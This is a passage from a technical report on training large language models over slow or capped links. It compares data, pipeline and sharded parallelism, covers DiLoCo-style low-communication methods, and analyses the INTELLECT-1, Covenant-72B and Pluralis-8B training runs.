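| Data parallelism | About 10 gigabits, or 1 gigabit for models of about one billion parameters | 27,000 tokens per machine per step at 10 gigabits, 267,000 at 1 gigabit |
| Full sharding | NVLink or fast InfiniBand | 70,000 tokens per card per micro-batch at 10 gigabits, with eight cards per machine |
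| Tensor parallelism | NVLink | 38 gigabytes per second per card at a width of 4,096 |

The pipeline rule agrees with the calculation for a few cards. Forgather's *Pipeline Parallel Training* reports "very little performance loss even over 1 Gigabit Ethernet". The main evidence is the Llama2-7B run in the worked example. That run probably used three RTX 3090s, because Forgather's documentation names that card for another test on the same layout. *Poseidon* lists a peak of 71 TFLOP/s for the 3090, so at 40 per cent MFU the three cards would have processed about 2,100 tokens per second and used 14 per cent of the link in each direction. Forgather's figure of 28 per cent fits if it is the sum of both directions. The worked example's estimate of 60 TFLOP/s per card assumed one-way traffic and would be too high for a 3090.

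Llama2-7B suits a slow network better than the small GPT-2 because it needs about 54 times as much computing per token but sends only about five times as much data across each boundary. It also has separate vocabulary tables for input and output, so the first and last stages have no shared gradients to combine. Inside the machine with two cards, the boundary carried only about 17 megabytes per second in each direction, so a faster link there would have made no difference. The worked example's eight-card pipeline would need slightly more than 1 gigabit per second.

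Forgather's data parallelism rule depends on model size, but the calculated threshold doesn't. This is probably because home users fine-tune with small batches. At 1 gigabit per second, two machines take about 16 seconds to exchange the gradients of a one-billion-parameter model and nearly two minutes for a seven-billion-parameter model. With only a few sequences per step, the cards spend most of their time waiting with either model, but the shorter wait is easier to tolerate. For 1 gigabit networks, Forgather also offers DiLoCo, which it says cuts communication about 500-fold.

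A faster link inside the machine would clearly help with full sharding. Forgather's *Samantha Finetune* gives speeds for fine-tuning on a single machine with RTX 4090s and no NVLink. Each test ran for only ten steps and the settings varied, so the figures are rough.

| Model and method | Cards | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, no splitting | 1 | 2,120 |
| 7 billion parameters, pipeline | 4 | 8,893 |
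| 7 billion parameters, full sharding | 5 | 1,360 |
| 1 billion parameters, no splitting | 1 | 12,844 |
| 1 billion parameters, pipeline | 2 | 20,452 |
| 1 billion parameters, data parallelism | 5 | 20,853 |

With full sharding, five cards were slower than one on the larger model. Each card had only 2,048 tokens per micro-batch, whereas the worked example puts the threshold for a 4090 at up to 12,000. Forgather's rule that sharding needs NVLink is therefore too strict inside a machine, provided the micro-batches are large enough for computation to cover the transfer time. Schultheis and Alistarh also showed that better software can do much to make up for the lack of NVLink there, but the rule is sound for Ethernet.

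The internal link also slowed data parallelism. With the smaller model, five cards were only 1.6 times as fast as one, and by a rough calculation they spent about 0.7 seconds of each step, or two thirds of it, exchanging gradients. NVLink would have removed most of that wait. But exchanging the same gradients between two machines over Ethernet would have taken about two seconds at 10 gigabits per second and 20 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, so the network would have been the main bottleneck with or without NVLink.

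Some machines have much worse internal connections than the driver's restrictions alone would explain. *Why 4 GPUs Can Be Slower Than 1 on Budget Clouds* describes training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with DDP on a rented server with four 4090s. The server processed 15.4 samples per second with one card, 4.5 with two and 14.0 with four. On Forgather's machine, which also had 4090s without NVLink, adding cards did speed up data-parallel training. A renter can therefore lose far more speed to a badly configured server than to the cap.

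Fast links inside each machine don't make up for a slow network between machines if the training method sends too much data over it. *InfiniBand vs Ethernet for Multi-Node LLM Fine-Tuning* tested full sharding on Microsoft's cloud servers, each with eight H100s connected by NVLink. Training a model with seven billion parameters across several servers was 26 to 28 times as fast over InfiniBand as over Ethernet, with the same NVLink connections in both cases.

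## DiLoCo and its successors: replicas that synchronise rarely

When each training step sends too much data over a slow network, one remedy is to synchronise less often. Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) to do this in 2023. The companies Prime Intellect and Covenant AI have since used DiLoCo or a descendant to train models of 10 and 72 billion parameters, respectively, over the internet.

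As in the worked example, these methods relieve only the links between replicas, not the capped links inside one.

### One round of DiLoCo

A round has five steps:

1. All replicas start from the same weights.
2. Each replica takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the data, usually with the AdamW optimizer.
3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with.
4. The replicas average these differences with an all-reduce.
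5. A second, outer optimizer treats the average as a gradient and updates the starting weights. Every replica continues from the result.

The outer update usually includes momentum, a running total of past changes:

momentum = 0.9 × old momentum + average difference

new weights = starting weights − r × (average difference + 0.9 × momentum)

Here r is the outer learning rate. With r at 1 and no momentum, the update would average the replicas' weights, which works less well. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 512 million parameters on eight replicas and got a loss of 2.76 with outer momentum and 2.87 without it, compared with 2.69 for ordinary data parallelism.

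Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, used simulations to estimate the network speed needed to train a 10-billion-parameter model with its cards computing half the time. Data parallelism needed about 105 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo needed 1.4 when it synchronised every 100 steps (H = 100).

Besides the usual training state, DiLoCo has to store the starting weights and the momentum, which together take eight bytes per parameter. For an eight-billion-parameter model that is 64 gigabytes, too much for gaming cards whose memory is already full. But the replicas need these numbers only when they synchronise, so they can keep them in main memory. Prime Intellect's software also runs the all-reduce and the outer update on the CPU, so blocking GPUDirect RDMA has no effect on these steps.

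### Smaller messages and less waiting

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the peak. Every H steps, the whole model has to cross the network at once while the cards wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to fix this.

First, the replicas synchronise the model in fragments of a few layers each, at different times. If there are two fragments and each synchronises every 100 steps (H = 100), one does so at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the other at 150, 250 and so on. Second, the replicas keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged fragment arrives a few steps later, each replica blends it with its own newer version. Third, the replicas send each number in four bits instead of 32, which makes the messages an eighth of the size.

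In a simulation of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second between sites were enough for the cards to spend 95 per cent of their time computing. Data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second respectively to reach the same level.

SparseLoCo, proposed by Sarfi and colleagues, sends only a small part of each difference. A replica divides the difference for each weight matrix into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers, picks the largest few in each block and rounds them to two bits. It shrinks whatever it didn't send by 5 per cent and adds it to the next round's difference. Small changes that keep pointing the same way therefore build up until they are large enough to send. This has much the same effect as outer momentum, so SparseLoCo drops the momentum.

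The table shows results for the 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas. The two DiLoCo-type methods synchronised every 15 steps. The last column is the message size multiplied by the number of synchronisations.

| Method | Final loss | Size of one message | Messages over the run, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2.69 | 1,020 MB | 2,500 GB |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 2.76 | 512 MB | 84 GB |
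| SparseLoCo, sending 3.1% of numbers | 2.70 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.8% of numbers | 2.79 | 5.5 MB | 0.9 GB |

SparseLoCo nearly matched data parallelism while sending about a nine-hundredth as much data. The saving is smaller in a large group because replicas send different subsets of their numbers, and the usual implementation doesn't add the messages together in transit. Instead, each replica downloads every other replica's message, so its incoming traffic grows with the number of participants.

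The blocks also work well with sharding, because each card can compress the part of the model it holds without data from the other cards. Compression therefore adds no traffic to a capped link.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, deals with failures and slow machines. In the earlier methods, every replica waits for the slowest. In Decoupled DiLoCo, replicas send fragments to a central program, which merges them once a minimum number of replicas have sent theirs and gives more weight to replicas that have processed more text. A replica that stalls misses some updates and catches up later.

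The method saves bandwidth in the same way as Streaming DiLoCo. It uses H fragments, so a replica sends one fragment per step and has about two steps to complete the exchange. Total traffic is about the same as in DiLoCo at equal precision, but it is spread evenly over time. The new benefit is reliability. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year, a conventional system that could continue with fewer chips did useful work 40 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for a system with 16 independent replicas. In a group with mixed hardware, a machine with capped links would also contribute less without holding up the others.

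### The traffic that remains inside a replica

These changes don't affect how the cards within a replica share their work. In the worked example's cluster, with full sharding inside each machine, 30 inner steps take 15 minutes to compute. With SparseLoCo at the compression that Covenant AI used, each machine would download about 1.5 gigabytes per round, which a 1 gigabit network could deliver in 12 seconds.

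Over the same 30 steps, sharding traffic would occupy the capped links for 11 minutes. Good software can transfer data while the cards compute, so the cap need not slow the run, but the margin is small. If the link in an RTX 4090 machine is half as fast, the transfers take 22 minutes and become the bottleneck.

The published bandwidth figures leave this traffic out. Douillard and colleagues note that their simulation covers only the bandwidth between data centres, not the links between local devices. Charles and colleagues assume a fast network inside each site in all their estimates of training time. These results therefore show how slow the outer network can be when the inner one is fast, whereas a link cap slows the inner one.

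### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens over 42 days in October and November 2024. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), the run began with four machines and grew to as many as 14. Thirty contributors supplied the machines from three continents. Each machine had eight H100 data-centre cards and held one replica of the model, fully sharded across the cards.

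The replicas synchronised every 100 steps and sent each number in eight bits, which together reduced traffic 400-fold compared with sending 32-bit gradients at every step. The 100 steps took about 38 minutes. The all-reduce then took a median of 103 seconds when all the machines were in the United States, 382 seconds with Europe included and 469 seconds with Asia as well. The cards therefore spent between 83 and 96 per cent of their time computing.

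With 14 machines, each had to send about 19 gigabytes per synchronisation. Over 469 seconds, that averages about 0.3 gigabits per second, although the best connections between machines carried 4. The slowest connection limited the whole ring, and connection speeds kept changing. The team's software measured the connections continuously and rearranged the ring to avoid the slowest ones.

These machines had NVLink. The report names it as the connection that sharding relied on inside each machine.

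### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI's run was larger and open to anyone with suitable hardware. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72.7-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using SparseLoCo with H set to 30. An average of 16.9 participants, and up to 20, contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part at some point. Because the participants were strangers, a validating program tested whether each contribution reduced the model's loss and chose which ones to include. A blockchain handled the rewards.

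From each block of 4,096 numbers, a participant sent 64, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send the whole block in uncompressed 32-bit form. Synchronising only every 30 steps brings the total reduction to about 4,400-fold, compared with sending uncompressed blocks at every step.

In each round, the cards computed for 20 minutes and everything else took an average of 70 seconds, so they spent about 94.5 per cent of their time computing. INTELLECT-1's cards spent a smaller share of their time computing, even though its model was a seventh of the size and they synchronised less than a third as often.

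The network speeds that Lidin and colleagues report are hard to reconcile with this. They say participants stayed within 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At the stated compression, one message is about 2 gigabytes, so collecting 19 means downloading 38 gigabytes. That would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second, and the cards would then compute for only about two thirds of the time. The 70 seconds fit much better if the limits were in megabytes, which would make the download speed about 4 gigabits per second. A data centre or a very good fibre line could reach that speed, but most home connections are much slower.

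Ordinary homes could not have taken part, because each participant needed at least eight B200s, a newer and faster data-centre card than the H100. The paper's hardware description gives only the type and number of cards, but Nvidia supplies the B200 on eight-card boards with NVLink, so the participants almost certainly had NVLink. Both runs therefore used fast links inside each replica and slow networks between replicas, and neither tested gaming cards.

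### What a capped link would have done to them

The worked example's full-sharding formula and capped link speed of 14.75 gigabytes per second allow a rough estimate. An H100 or B200 that lost NVLink but kept peer-to-peer access would do about twice as well.

INTELLECT-1's batch was 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens. This must be the figure for one machine, because it implies about 440 TFLOP/s per card, close to the speed implied by the reported 43 per cent MFU. Each card therefore processed 16 sequences per step, which took about 23 seconds. Sending the 52.5 gigabytes for each micro-batch over the capped link would take 3.6 seconds.

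The outcome depends on the micro-batch size, which the report doesn't give. With one sequence at a time, the transfers would take 57 seconds per step, and the 38 minutes of computing would stretch to at least 95 minutes. With four at a time, the transfers would take 14 seconds per step and could overlap entirely with the computing. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the training records take up 20, so four sequences would probably fit if the cards recomputed most activations.

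Covenant-72B had less room to adapt. Each card processed 24 sequences of 2,048 tokens in about 40 seconds. The records for 72.7 billion parameters take up about 145 of the roughly 180 gigabytes on each B200, which leaves space for perhaps eight sequences at a time. Each micro-batch of eight would send 382 gigabytes over the capped link, which would take 26 seconds. The 24 sequences would need three micro-batches and take 78 seconds instead of 40, so the 20-minute computing window would become 39 minutes. For computing to last as long as the transfers, each card would have to process about 16 sequences at a time, and their activations would not fit in memory.

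| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Cards in one replica | 8 H100s | 8 B200s |
| Replicas | Up to 14 | Up to 20 |
| Inner steps per round | 100 | 30 |
| Computing per round | 38 min | 20 min |
| Synchronising per round | 1.7 to 7.8 min | 1.2 min |
| Computing per inner step | 23 s | 40 s |
| Sharding over a capped link, per inner step (estimate) | 14 to 57 s | 78 s or more |
| Idle time with a pipeline instead (estimate) | 5% | 4% |

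The last row shows that if the eight cards in each machine had formed a pipeline, each boundary would have carried less than 0.4 gigabytes per second in either run, which host staging handles easily. Both runs had enough sequences per step to keep an eight-stage pipeline busy almost all the time. So although a capped link would have made the method both teams chose much slower, at least for Covenant-72B, using a pipeline instead would have recovered nearly all of the lost speed.

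The cap would also matter less on slower cards. For INTELLECT-1's model, a card that computes at less than about 175 TFLOP/s takes longer to process one sequence than the capped link takes to carry the sharding traffic. At the worked example's 100 TFLOP/s, the computing takes 6.3 seconds and the transfers take 3.6 seconds. A machine with eight RTX 5090s could hold this model with about 12 gigabytes per card to spare. It would have trained the model several times more slowly than a machine with H100s, mostly because its cards compute more slowly.

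Memory is a harder limit for Covenant-72B. Its training records come to more than 1,160 gigabytes, which would fill 37 RTX 5090s or 49 RTX 4090s before counting activations. One replica would have to span at least five machines. Traffic within the replica would then cross the network at every step, and synchronising rarely with other replicas would not reduce it. A participant with gaming cards would need a way to split one replica over slow connections, a problem Pluralis Research has worked on.

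### What more replicas cost

Synchronising rarely also makes training less efficient, because the replicas drift apart between rounds. Charles and colleagues measured the effect by training models of 35 million to 10 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, with H set to 30. The table shows how far the final loss was above or below that of data parallelism.

| Parameters | One replica | Two replicas | Four replicas | Eight replicas |
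|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

A single replica with an outer optimizer did slightly better than ordinary training, so the outer update helps on its own. Adding replicas made the result worse, but this penalty shrank as models grew, and with two replicas it disappeared.

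With four replicas, however, the penalty fell steadily up to 2.4 billion parameters and then levelled off at a little under 0.3 per cent. (For the four-billion-parameter model, the paper prints 0.18 per cent, but its loss figures give 0.27.) The team tuned the smaller models' settings by trial but predicted those of the two largest, so the settings may partly explain why the penalty stopped falling. Still, only the two-replica results support the trend that would make the penalty vanish in very large models.

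Small percentages of loss can correspond to a lot of computing. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the cost of going from one replica to eight at about 1.5 times the compute for the same performance. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results gives a similar answer. For N parameters and M replicas, they found:

loss = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

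Using eight replicas raises the loss by 2.4 per cent. Offsetting this takes about 28 per cent more parameters and 28 per cent more training text, which together require 1.6 times the compute.

That formula uses one exponent for all model sizes, so it doesn't show that results improve as models grow. Applying the same conversion to the measured losses, with the fitted curve for eight replicas, gives about 2.2 times the compute at 35 million parameters, 1.5 times at 550 million and 1.3 times at 2.4 billion. Epoch AI's figure is probably too high for eight replicas of models as large as those people train over the internet, though this study included no eight-replica runs at that size.

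Epoch AI also estimates that 10,000 replicas would naively need six times the compute, assuming that every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the compute needed by 1.5. The fitted formula gives nearly nine times. Both figures extrapolate from eight replicas to more than a thousand times as many.

Sarfi and colleagues went up to 32 replicas with their 512-million-parameter model, and the penalty grew faster than Epoch AI's rule implies.

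| Inner steps | DiLoCo loss, 8 replicas | DiLoCo loss, 32 replicas | Best SparseLoCo loss, 32 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.76 | 2.82 | 2.77 |
| 50 | 2.81 | 2.93 | 2.88 |
| 100 | 2.87 | 3.05 | 3.02 |

By the rough guide of the formula above, increasing the number of replicas from eight to 32 multiplies the compute DiLoCo needs by about 1.5 with 15 inner steps, 2.3 with 50 and 3.4 with 100. Additional replicas therefore do the most harm on slow networks, which require many inner steps. SparseLoCo did better than DiLoCo in each case, but its loss rose by similar amounts as replicas were added. These models are small, though, and Charles and colleagues found that infrequent synchronisation harms larger models less.

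The two large runs don't show whether their training method made the models worse, because nobody trained the same models in the ordinary way for comparison. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on nearly twice as much text. But Covenant AI also had newer and better-filtered data, which could hide a considerable loss of quality from the method.

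When a model fits on one card, ordinary data parallelism over the capped link is much more efficient than making each card its own replica. Separate replicas would hardly need to communicate within a machine, but there would be eight times as many of them. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, going from one replica to eight takes about 1.4 times the compute by the conversion above. With data parallelism and 500,000 tokens per machine per step, as in the worked example, exchanging gradients inside the machine lengthens the step by about 6 per cent.

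Batch size also becomes a problem with very many replicas. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch grows only as the number of replicas to the power of 0.34. At 10,000 replicas, it would be about 23 times as large as for one, so each replica would process less than 1/400 as much text per step as a replica training alone.

When each machine gets a smaller share of the batch, its cards have less computation to overlap with their internal traffic. In the worked example, full sharding over the capped link needs about 47,000 tokens per machine in each micro-batch. If the best batch for a single machine were 500,000 tokens, each machine's share would fall below 47,000 at about 36 machines. Beyond that point, the capped link would be the bottleneck however rarely the machines synchronised, unless the builder switched to a pipeline.

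## Pluralis-8B: one model spread over home internet connections

Pluralis Research, a company that develops training over the internet, splits each replica of a model across internet connections, whereas DiLoCo-type runs keep each replica behind fast links. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its main test, a language model called Pluralis-8B with 8.6 billion parameters. The run processed 500 billion tokens in 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Over that time, 330 contributor nodes took part, each a single graphics card, alongside a smaller set that Pluralis ran itself. The company published its account in July.

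Pluralis says its earlier run, Node0, drew more than 1,700 consumer-grade cards to train a model of similar size, but the run processed only 36.6 billion tokens.

### Who supplied the computing

Pluralis admitted gaming cards, workstation cards and one data-centre model, the L40S. Gaming cards (RTX 4090s and 5090s) made up 55 per cent of the 330 nodes, workstation cards 23 per cent and L40S cards 22 per cent. Pluralis took at most about 60 contributors at a time, and gaming cards made up a smaller share of these, falling from about half in late May to about 40 per cent in late June, when the L40S was the most common model.

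Few of these cards can have been in ordinary home computers, because the median contributor had 504 gigabytes of main memory and a download speed of 703 megabits per second. Pluralis' *Agora Client*, a guide for contributors, explains how to rent a 4090 by the hour and warns that "a residential-grade uplink is not enough". So "home internet" better describes the slowest connections the system accepts than the typical one.

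The model has seven pipeline stages. Contributors could join only the five in the middle.

| Stage | Layers | Pluralis' cards | Contributors' cards | Rated speed of all cards (TFLOP/s) | Share of time cards were busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6, plus input vocabulary table | 8 | 0 | 4,030 | 87% |
| Each of five middle stages | 4 | 4 | About 12 | 5,300–5,700 | 42–50% |
| Last | 6, plus output layer | 16 | 0 | 8,061 | 81% |

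Avraham and colleagues don't say what share of the work Pluralis's own cards did, but their figures allow an estimate. The cards in the first and last stages average 504 TFLOP/s, the rating of the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. If Pluralis used the same card in the middle stages, its 44 cards supplied about 56 per cent of the rated computing power and contributors supplied the other 44 per cent.

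The contributors did a smaller share of the finished work, roughly a fifth of the total. Every stage had to process about 2,500 sequences a minute, and a typical contributor managed about 80. Twelve contributors therefore handled nearly two fifths of a middle stage's work, and Pluralis' four cards presumably did the rest. The middle stages account for a little over half of the model's arithmetic. The contributors' overall share may have been closer to a quarter, because the average of 80 includes hours when new contributors were still catching up. Pluralis' cards also did the first 5,000 of the 60,000 training steps alone, before the run opened to the public.

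### The route of one sequence

A worker is a program that runs one card and holds one stage. Pluralis also runs programs called trainers, which need no graphics card and hold no part of the model. A trainer sends a sequence of 4,096 tokens to a worker in the first stage, gets the activations back, and forwards them to a worker in the second stage. It continues until the last stage has computed the loss, then sends the gradients back through the same workers in reverse order. At each stage it picks the worker with the least outstanding work relative to its speed, so faster cards receive more sequences. It skips workers that have stopped responding.

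The 745 trainers each handled one sequence at a time, and about 42 sequences finished every second, so a sequence took about 18 seconds to go through the model and back. The cards spent only a few of those seconds computing. But because hundreds of sequences were in progress at once, most cards had work to do while others waited for data.

Workers don't store activations between the forward and backward passes. They recompute them when the gradients arrive, so a worker is easy to replace. Each middle stage has about 907 million parameters, so the parameters and gradients take up about seven gigabytes on the card, and the optimizer state stays in main memory. Small cards can join without limiting the size of the model, as Epoch AI points out, and this is the design's main advantage for them.

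### Sending 51 numbers instead of 5,120

Without compression, the pipeline would be far too slow. Activations are hard to compress, unlike gradients in data parallelism, because errors made at one boundary carry forward into every later layer. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) avoids these errors by changing the model so that its activations can be represented with fewer numbers.

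Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total for every token. In Pluralis-8B, this total consists of 5,120 numbers, which each stage passes to the next. If every layer could add only multiples of one fixed list of 5,120 numbers, the sum of the layers' additions would also be a multiple of that list, and one number per token would describe it exactly. Pluralis-8B's layers can add combinations of about 51 such lists, or directions, so about 51 numbers per token are enough. These directions define a subspace of the full 5,120-dimensional space.

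The total also includes each token's starting values, which don't fit into so few directions. The model therefore splits these values into a fixed part, which every stage can look up for itself, and a trainable part that stays within the subspace. If X is the running total, F the fixed part and U the shared matrix whose columns are the 51 directions, then:

sent = (X − F) × U

rebuilt = sent × Uᵀ + F = X

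The second line recovers X exactly because X − F already lies in the subspace. The backward pass compresses the gradient in the same way. Earlier layers can change the total only in these 51 directions, so the rest of the gradient doesn't affect their weights and the sender can leave it out.

Ramasinghe and colleagues chose this restriction because the matrices that produce each layer's additions tend to concentrate on a few directions during ordinary training anyway. They observed this in an uncompressed two-billion-parameter model. In Pluralis-8B the restriction is part of the architecture, so the model stores only the small part of each matrix that it can use. An unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion parameters instead of 8.6 billion. The last stage sends no activations onward, so its layers are not restricted, according to Pluralis' *Memory & Communication*.

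For one sequence, the traffic across a boundary in each direction is:

before: 4,096 tokens × 5,120 numbers × 32 bits = 671 megabits

after: 4,096 tokens × 51.2 numbers × 32 bits = 6.7 megabits

At 200 megabits per second, the uncompressed transfer takes 3.4 seconds and the compressed one 0.03. A card in a middle stage typically needed 0.28 seconds to compute a batch, so without compression it would have spent more than 90% of its time waiting. Using 16 bits per number, as in the worked example, would halve the traffic, but the uncompressed transfer would still take about six times as long as the computing.

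### Averaging weights in the background

About 16 workers held copies of each middle stage and trained on different sequences. With ordinary data parallelism, each worker would have had to send 29 gigabits of gradients per step (907 million parameters at 32 bits each). That would have taken 145 seconds at 200 megabits per second, but a whole training step took about 50 seconds. Node0 compressed the gradients, but its workers still had to finish each exchange before they could continue.

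In Pluralis-8B, each worker updates its own weights from its own gradients, so the copies drift apart. Every 20 steps, the workers in a stage average 5 per cent of their weights, a different 5 per cent each time. Each weight is therefore averaged once every 400 steps, or about every five and a half hours. This works better with weights than with gradients because weights change little from one step to the next, so an average that arrives late is still useful.

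| Traffic for one worker in a middle stage | Ordinary method | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for one sequence, across one boundary | 671 megabits | 6.7 megabits |
| Time at 200 megabits per second | 3.4 s | 0.03 s |
| Keeping copies of a stage in line, sent each time | 29,000 megabits | 1,450 megabits |
| Time at 200 megabits per second | 145 s | 7 s |
| How often | Every step | Every 20 steps |

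The cards keep training during an exchange, so a worker's weights have changed by the time the average comes back. Overwriting them would erase a few steps of learning, so the worker instead takes the difference between the average and the weights it sent, and adds that to its current weights. Contributors send their weights only to Pluralis' machines, which average them and return the result, so a contributor who disconnects halfway through can't spoil the exchange for the others.

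The drift is also why gradients have to return to the worker that ran the forward pass. Another copy of the stage would repeat that pass with slightly different weights and produce the wrong gradients. In a test with a model of about one billion parameters, sending gradients to any available copy left the loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps.

New workers take about seven hours to catch up. For 400 steps they only receive averages, and for another 100 they process sequences while their optimizers settle. Contributors joined 669 times during the run, which works out to an average stay of about three days, so a card spent roughly a tenth of its stay catching up.

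### Thresholds of 200 megabits and 80 milliseconds

Contributors needed a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second and a round-trip delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. According to Pluralis' *Requirements*, the delay limit in practice excluded anyone outside North America, where the other machines were.

Avraham and colleagues based these limits partly on a calculation that a worker would need about 186 megabits per second in a busy period, when it might handle three forward and three backward transfers a second while completing a weight exchange in ten seconds.

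They then imitated the traffic of one stage with four workers on fast connections and 16 simulated contributors, whose bandwidth and delay they could set. At 200 megabits per second, fewer than 15 per cent of weight exchanges were incomplete at any delay up to 120 milliseconds, and exchanges took less than 30 seconds on average. Incomplete exchanges were more common at 50 and 100 megabits per second. They still delivered nearly all of their data, so speed mattered more in the choice of 80 milliseconds. At longer delays, the simulated stage processed noticeably fewer tokens.

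The live run confirmed this. Above the 200-megabit minimum, more bandwidth did not change how many sequences a contributor processed. Longer delays reduced output, from 98 sequences a minute among the nearest contributors to 58 among the most distant. Some of that drop came from the graphics cards, since half of the nearest group used the L40S and none of the most distant did.

### Efficiency against H100s

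The run settled at about 170,000 tokens per second. To compare it with a data centre, Avraham and colleagues divide this figure by the combined rated 16-bit speed of all the participating cards, about 40,000 TFLOP/s. This gives 4.2 tokens per trillion operations that the cards could have performed. Their baseline is a Llama model with eight billion parameters on H100s, using full sharding over NVLink. Pluralis lists the baseline at 6.74 tokens per trillion operations on the run's public dashboard, which makes Pluralis-8B about 63 per cent as efficient.

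Repeated forward passes may explain much of the gap. They make up a quarter of the arithmetic, so if the baseline stored all its activations instead, the repeated passes alone would lower the figure to about 75 per cent. The comparison leaves out the computers that ran the 745 trainers.

The 63 per cent is also an average over two different groups of cards. Cards in the first and last stages, which ran in data centres, reached an MFU of 36 to 39 per cent. Those in the middle stages reached about 20 per cent, half the dashboard's figure for the centralised baseline. Pluralis kept more cards in the middle stages than it needed so that cards leaving wouldn't slow the run, and it is hard to tell how much of the idle time that explains.

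The cluster was small in absolute terms. About 26 H100s, or a little more than three eight-card servers, would have matched the throughput of the roughly 100 cards in the run. This estimate uses Nvidia's rating of 989 TFLOP/s per H100 and assumes the baseline's efficiency, at which each H100 would process about 6,700 tokens per second.

### No traffic between cards in one machine

Capping the links between cards in one machine would not affect this design, because each worker uses only one card. Activations travel between workers and trainers over the internet, and weights travel between main memory and Pluralis' machines.

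This also holds for contributors with several cards. According to Pluralis' *Advanced*, they must start a separate copy of the program for each card, with its own network port and identity, and each copy can use only its own card. Two cards in the same machine therefore take part as if they were in separate machines. If they held neighbouring stages, the activations would leave the machine, go to a trainer and come back. If they held the same stage, each would send its weights to Pluralis separately.

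The cards still use their PCIe slots because the optimizer runs on the computer's processor. At each step, a card copies its gradients to main memory and receives new weights, about 3.6 gigabytes each way. On a PCIe 4.0 slot, these copies take roughly 0.3 seconds of a 50-second step. Neither blocking peer-to-peer access nor the lack of NVLink affects them.

Pluralis' *Training Architecture* describes a newer version in which workers send activations straight to the next stage, so two cards in one machine could end up exchanging data. But they would do so through the ordinary network software, and at the pace of a typical contributor each would send only about one megabyte per second in each direction, which is thousands of times slower than host staging on a 4090.

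An owner of several cards does run short of network capacity and main memory. Under Pluralis' rules, eight cards would need 640 gigabytes of memory and, for each to have the minimum bandwidth, a connection of 1.6 gigabits per second. During the run, Pluralis also limited each account to two cards, which it later raised to five.

### What the restriction costs

The final training loss was 2.41. Avraham and colleagues compare the run with a reference run on a dedicated cluster and say that it finished within a small margin of the reference, but they don't give the size of the gap. The reference run covers only the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, and its loss was slightly lower over those steps.

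The reference model used the same compressed activations and sparse averaging, so the comparison measures the harm done by unreliable machines but not any harm done by the compression or the sparse averaging. The unreliable machines seem to have done little harm. When a large group of contributors left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. In the smaller test model, learning slowed clearly only when fewer than about 85 per cent of workers completed the weight exchanges.

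Published results conflict on whether this compression reduces quality. Ramasinghe and colleagues report 100-fold compression with no loss of quality, including for a Llama model with eight billion parameters spread over four regions. In *ResBM*, Aboudib, Brady and colleagues (2026), who work at Macrocosmos, a company with a competing method, used Pluralis' own code to train a model with the seven-stage layout of Pluralis-8B on 11 billion tokens. Its loss was about 0.19 higher than that of an uncompressed model. In their tests of models with 2 and 3.5 billion parameters and a boundary after almost every layer, the gap reached 0.40 to 0.45 and was still growing.

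Macrocosmos has a stake in this result. The test used about 2 per cent as much text as the real run, and Aboudib and colleagues trained each model only once. They also compared models after equal time rather than equal text, so any difference in speed affects the gap. Still, this is the only outside test of the eight-billion-parameter layout, and unlike the Pluralis-8B reference, it includes a comparison with an uncompressed model.

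Making up a gap of 0.19 on a loss of about 3 would take between three and four times the compute, by the conversion used for DiLoCo above. That conversion comes from different models and data, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the restriction could add more to the compute needed than the drop to 63 per cent efficiency does. The efficiency figure counts tokens, not how much the model learns from them.

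Other designs may narrow the gap. Aboudib and colleagues' method compresses only at the boundaries, through small added layers, and leaves the rest of the model unrestricted. In the eight-billion-parameter test, its gap was 0.15, a modest improvement. Pluralis has also announced a way to adapt existing open models over connections of about 200 megabits per second without changing their architecture, though adapting a finished model is a smaller task than training one from scratch.

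### Larger models

By the worked example's formula, INTELLECT-1 took more than twice as much computing as Pluralis-8B, and Covenant-72B took nearly 19 times as much. Pluralis' largest model so far has 13 billion parameters. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists it as a systems test from September 2026, with 62.4 billion tokens.

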